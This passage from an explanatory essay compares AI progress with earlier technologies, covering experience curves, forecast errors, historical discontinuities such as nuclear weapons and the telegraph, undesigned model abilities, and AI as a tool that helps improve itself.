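where p₀ is the cost at the start, t is the number of years since then, and μ is the rate of change (negative if the cost is falling).

The two laws often give nearly the same forecast. If total production grows exponentially, as x = e^(gt), Wright's formula becomes c₁ × e^(−bgt), which is Moore's law with μ = −bg. The forecasts diverge when that growth rate changes. AI forecasters face the same choice when they plot loss against compute or against dates. In 2026, OpenAI's losses departed from their trend over time, but there was no sign that a scaling law had failed.

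### How well the curves forecast

Nagy and colleagues compared several such formulas in 2013. In a passage quoted by *Technological Parasitism* (2019), they report that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The square root of the logarithmic error typically grew by 0.025 (2.5%) a year. If the error starts at zero, its square root reaches 0.5 after 20 years, which makes the logarithmic error 0.25. The forecast cost would then be off by a factor of about 1.3 if the logarithm is natural, or 1.8 if it is base 10.

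A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found Wright's law only slightly better. When one law's cost forecast was too high, the other's usually was too, by a similar amount.

Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how far to trust a forecast for any one technology. They took historical costs for 53 technologies, pretended at each point not to know what came next, and compared their forecasts with the later costs. In their basic model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by μ plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. The typical error in a forecast of the logarithm is then

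K × √(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term under the root comes from shocks that haven't happened yet. The second comes from having estimated the trend from a limited record, and it dominates in long forecasts. For an invented technology with yearly shocks of about 10% and 15 past changes, the formula gives:

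| Years ahead | Typical error in cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | A factor of 1.11 |
| 5 | A factor of 1.29 |
| 10 | A factor of 1.50 |
| 20 | A factor of 1.98 |

Actual forecast errors grow faster than this because a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another, so Farmer and Lafond added a correction for such runs.

Several forecasts of AI time horizons were wrong by a factor of two within a year, whereas forecasts for the invented technology would take 20 years to be that far off. Measured in time, though, the AI error is smaller. A factor of two is only three to seven months of progress for AI, but more than six years for a product whose price falls by 10% a year. The first comparison matters to a planner who needs to know how capable AI will be on a given date, and the second to one who needs to know when AI will reach a given level.

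Solar panels are the best-known success of such curves. Adjusted for inflation, the price of a watt of solar capacity fell about 2,330-fold between 1956 and 2013. Using data on all 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

AI has improved regularly, as have solar panels, computer chips and many other products, but not all technologies do. The price of coal has fluctuated for 150 years with no long-term trend. Nuclear electricity in the United States became two or three times more expensive, and for several decades expert forecasts of its cost were too low by a factor of about three.

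The curves still measure different things. Solar curves track the cost of a watt, which matters directly to anyone buying a panel, and a cheaper watt does the same work as an expensive one. AI scaling curves track loss, and an AI company's customers don't benefit directly from a lower loss.

### Jumps in earlier technologies

The best survey of past jumps is the research group AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020). It defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what one would expect by extrapolation, and measures its size in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a technology has been gaining two units a year and jumps from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

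The group examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twenty trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. Because noisy data can produce apparent jumps by chance, the group also judged whether each jump was a clear break from the earlier trend. Ten events produced clear breaks that were each equal to more than a century of earlier progress.

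Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic case. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that explosives had taken about a thousand years to improve from half the power of TNT, by weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

AI Impacts looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps, so its figures give a loose upper limit on how common jumps are. Even in this sample, large, clear jumps accounted for only about 14% of all progress.

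The two AI trends in the survey were smooth by this standard. The ratings of the best chess programs never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was not a jump of that size either, although the record before it covered only two years.

A similar calculation for mathematics in 2026 gives a different answer. In six months, 32 leading open problems were solved. At the earlier record of four a year, they would have taken eight years, so the jump was seven and a half years even compared with the record pace. If the usual pace was three a year or less, the jump was over ten years, which is large enough for AI Impacts to count it. It would still be far smaller than the jump from TNT to nuclear weapons.

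The choice of measure can create or remove a jump in the history of a technology, as it can for language models. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, took 16 hours to carry a message of 98 words. AI Impacts measured transatlantic speed with a 140-character message, and on that measure the cable was 2,085 years ahead of trend. For a message of more than about 1,400 words, a ship would have been faster. The size of a jump also depends on the expected trend. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the same period, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that was already accelerating.

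Gradual progress can also produce a jump when it crosses a threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909, but it couldn't cross the Atlantic, so it had no effect on the record for the fastest crossing. Aeroplanes got steadily faster and flew further. When one made the crossing without stopping in 1919, it was about four times as fast as a liner, so sixteen years of gradual improvement showed up in the record all at once.

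All-or-nothing marking of fifty-token answers works much the same way. In both cases, someone who followed the hidden trend had a chance of predicting the jump. Grace makes this point about the first intercontinental missiles. An unpowered missile has to start very fast to cross an ocean, so anyone who saw rocket speeds rising faster than aeroplane speeds could have forecast a jump in how fast weapons could be delivered.

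Grace also noticed that 15 of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace made this observation quickly and thought it needed checking. If it holds for AI, people who see a jump should expect faster progress afterwards, not a return to the old rate.

Jumps are clearly not new, but we can't tell from this survey whether they are more common in AI than elsewhere. AI Impacts measures jumps by years of progress, while most studies of emergent abilities compare models of different sizes, often from the same year.

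### Unforeseen uses and missing theory

Inventors have often been wrong about how their inventions would be used. In an 1878 article, Thomas Edison listed dictation before music among the possible uses of the phonograph. Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern* to carry passengers to the Far East. The ship was about five times as heavy as any before it and never attracted enough traffic to fill it. After years of losses its owners sold it, and in 1866 it laid the second working telegraph cable across the Atlantic.

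Useful inventions have also preceded the theories that explain them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of how much work an engine could get from heat. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but pharmacologists did not discover how it relieves pain until 1971.

These cases differ in what was unknown. Edison knew that the phonograph could record music, and Brunel knew how much the ship could hold, but both misjudged what people would want. OpenAI, by contrast, did not know about one of GPT-3's abilities until a user made websites with it. Drugs are a closer precedent, since a chemist can know a molecule's exact structure and still have to test it to learn what it does in the body.

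Superconductors, materials that conduct electricity with no resistance when cold enough, are an even closer parallel to AI. Physicists found the first in 1911, and it had to be cooled to about 4 kelvin (4 degrees above absolute zero). A 1957 theory explained the effect and won a Nobel Prize, and physicists took it to rule out superconductors that worked above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found that a ceramic, a kind of material where few would have looked, superconducted at around that limit. A related ceramic worked at more than 90 kelvin the next year, and by 1988 the record was about 125.

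In this case, a respected theory had led specialists not to expect what they then found. AI researchers were arguably less misled in 2022, because they had no accepted theory of which abilities a model would acquire. Throughout the history of technology, people have often been surprised by what a technology could do, and have often not known why it worked.

### Abilities that nobody designed

Unlike a dynamo, whose makers design each part for a chosen function, a language model has many abilities that its makers discover by testing it. Azeem Azhar, who writes about fast-moving technologies, told the economist Paul Krugman in *Talking With Azeem Azhar* (2026) that there is no good theory of how to build these models, and that companies develop them "almost like in a petri dish". A new release may be worse than the last at some tasks because developers give up one strength to gain another.

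A strong objection is that people have been growing things they didn't design since prehistory. Baily and colleagues reproduce a list of general-purpose technologies that begins with the domestication of plants, around 9000 BCE. Early farmers knew nothing about genes. They kept seed from the plants they liked and learned what they had produced by growing it. If plant domestication counts as a general-purpose technology, people were already developing one by selection and testing about 11,000 years ago.

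The difference may therefore lie in the number of abilities. A farmer who selects wheat for larger grains may also get a plant that resists drought, but all its traits are still those of a plant. A single training run can produce a model that translates Italian, writes software and answers legal questions. Computers are a harder objection to answer, because they can also do all these things if someone writes the programs. But for most of the computer's history, someone had to write a program for each new use, whereas the first person to try a task with a language model may find that the model can already do it.

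Two facts make this difference smaller. The abilities are more related than they look, because the training text contains examples of Italian, code and law. Companies have also begun to choose more of the abilities by training models on particular tasks, such as using office software. As this kind of training grows, makers will intend more of a model's abilities, though they can still get others they didn't plan.

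### Azhar's claim about capability

Azhar has a different account of what is new. You On AI Field Guide's *General-Purpose Technology* summarizes him as saying that machine learning made capability scale reliably for the first time. Progress had previously depended on occasional insights. When adding computation and data began to increase capability predictably, developers could run AI development like an industrial process, and intelligence began to follow a learning curve, as solar panels and batteries do.

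Scaling laws did let companies estimate what their money would buy, at least as measured by a model's loss. The strongest objection is that a scaling law isn't a learning curve in Wright's sense. Wright's curve describes how aeroplanes become cheaper to build as a factory makes more of them, whereas a scaling law describes how a model improves as its developer spends more on it. Baily and colleagues similarly argue that productivity rises only when people can do more with the same inputs, so they look for "shifts in scaling law functions, not movement along the curves".

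AI's falling costs come from better training methods and cheaper hardware. Baily and colleagues compare two graphics processors, the chips that do most of AI's arithmetic. A $349 chip from 2007 could do 0.3 trillion operations a second, while a $299 chip from 2024 could do 15.1 trillion. The price of a given amount of computation fell about 59-fold, halving roughly every three years. This is an ordinary cost curve of the kind Farmer and Lafond studied. Better methods, which Kaplan has credited with most of AI's recent gains, still depend on insight, so progress has not become purely industrial.

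Chess programs improved steadily for more than three decades, and a chess rating measures capability, so "for the first time" is also too strong. Language models added breadth, in that one investment now improves average performance across many subjects.

Azhar writes on his website that every exponential technology follows a learning curve and that AI is on "the steepest one we've ever measured", though he gives no figures there. By that description, AI is an extreme case of a familiar pattern. AI time horizons have recently doubled in under four months, compared with two years for transistor counts under Moore's law, but the comparison is loose because hours of human work and transistors are very different units.

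### A technology that helps to improve itself

Baily and colleagues argue that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and an "invention of a method of invention", a tool that makes research more efficient. Such tools can raise the rate of growth for a long time, whereas an ordinary invention gives a single gain.

Suppose output per hour is 100 today and normally grows by 1.5% a year. In one case, an invention adds a one-time 2% gain. In another, a research tool raises yearly growth to 2%.

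| Years from now | No invention | One-off 2% gain | Growth of 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 107.7 | 109.9 | 110.4 |
| 20 | 134.7 | 137.4 | 148.6 |
| 40 | 181.4 | 185.0 | 220.8 |

After five years, an economist could barely tell the two inventions apart. After 40 years, the research tool has added more than ten times as much as the other invention, so early productivity figures are a poor guide to which kind of technology AI is.

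They argue that generative models can help with four parts of research. The models can fill in missing or blurred data, such as an image of a remote galaxy, and analyse large bodies of text. The models can also draft grant applications and literature reviews, and simulate objects or patients closely enough to replace some experiments. There was little direct evidence for this in 2025. One automated research system could produce a paper for about $15, but when outsiders tested it, five of 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. An early version of the Baily paper cited a study claiming large gains in materials science, which the researcher's own university later questioned.

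Their update the following spring, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious, calling the evidence for the double classification "suggestive" where the earlier paper called it "substantial". Among other things, it questions whether a model that predicts text grasps the structure of what it describes well enough to find fundamental laws. The proofs and attacks on ciphers that AI produced later that year greatly strengthen the case in mathematics and cryptography. They don't settle whether AI can discover laws of nature, which requires evidence about the world as well as proof.

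The most serious objection to treating this as new comes from the 2025 paper's own lists. Its general-purpose technologies include printing, computers and the internet, and its inventions of methods of invention include the printing press, the personal computer and the internet's basic protocol. If AI belongs on both lists, it is at least the fourth technology to do so. The update adds that AI may only replace the fading contribution of earlier software, including older forms of machine learning. In that case, AI could be a real invention in the method of invention without making productivity grow any faster than before.

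Computers also helped improve themselves, because engineers used them to design better chips. But people supplied the ideas, and a new generation of chips took years. AI models can now propose a method, write the code and run the experiment, and their successors may follow within months. If AI does most of this work, its developers will understand less of how each new model was made, and past trends will be a weaker guide to the next model. None of the earlier technologies on both lists took over the work of inventing their successors. AI has not fully done so either, and METR's estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at Anthropic is still disputed.
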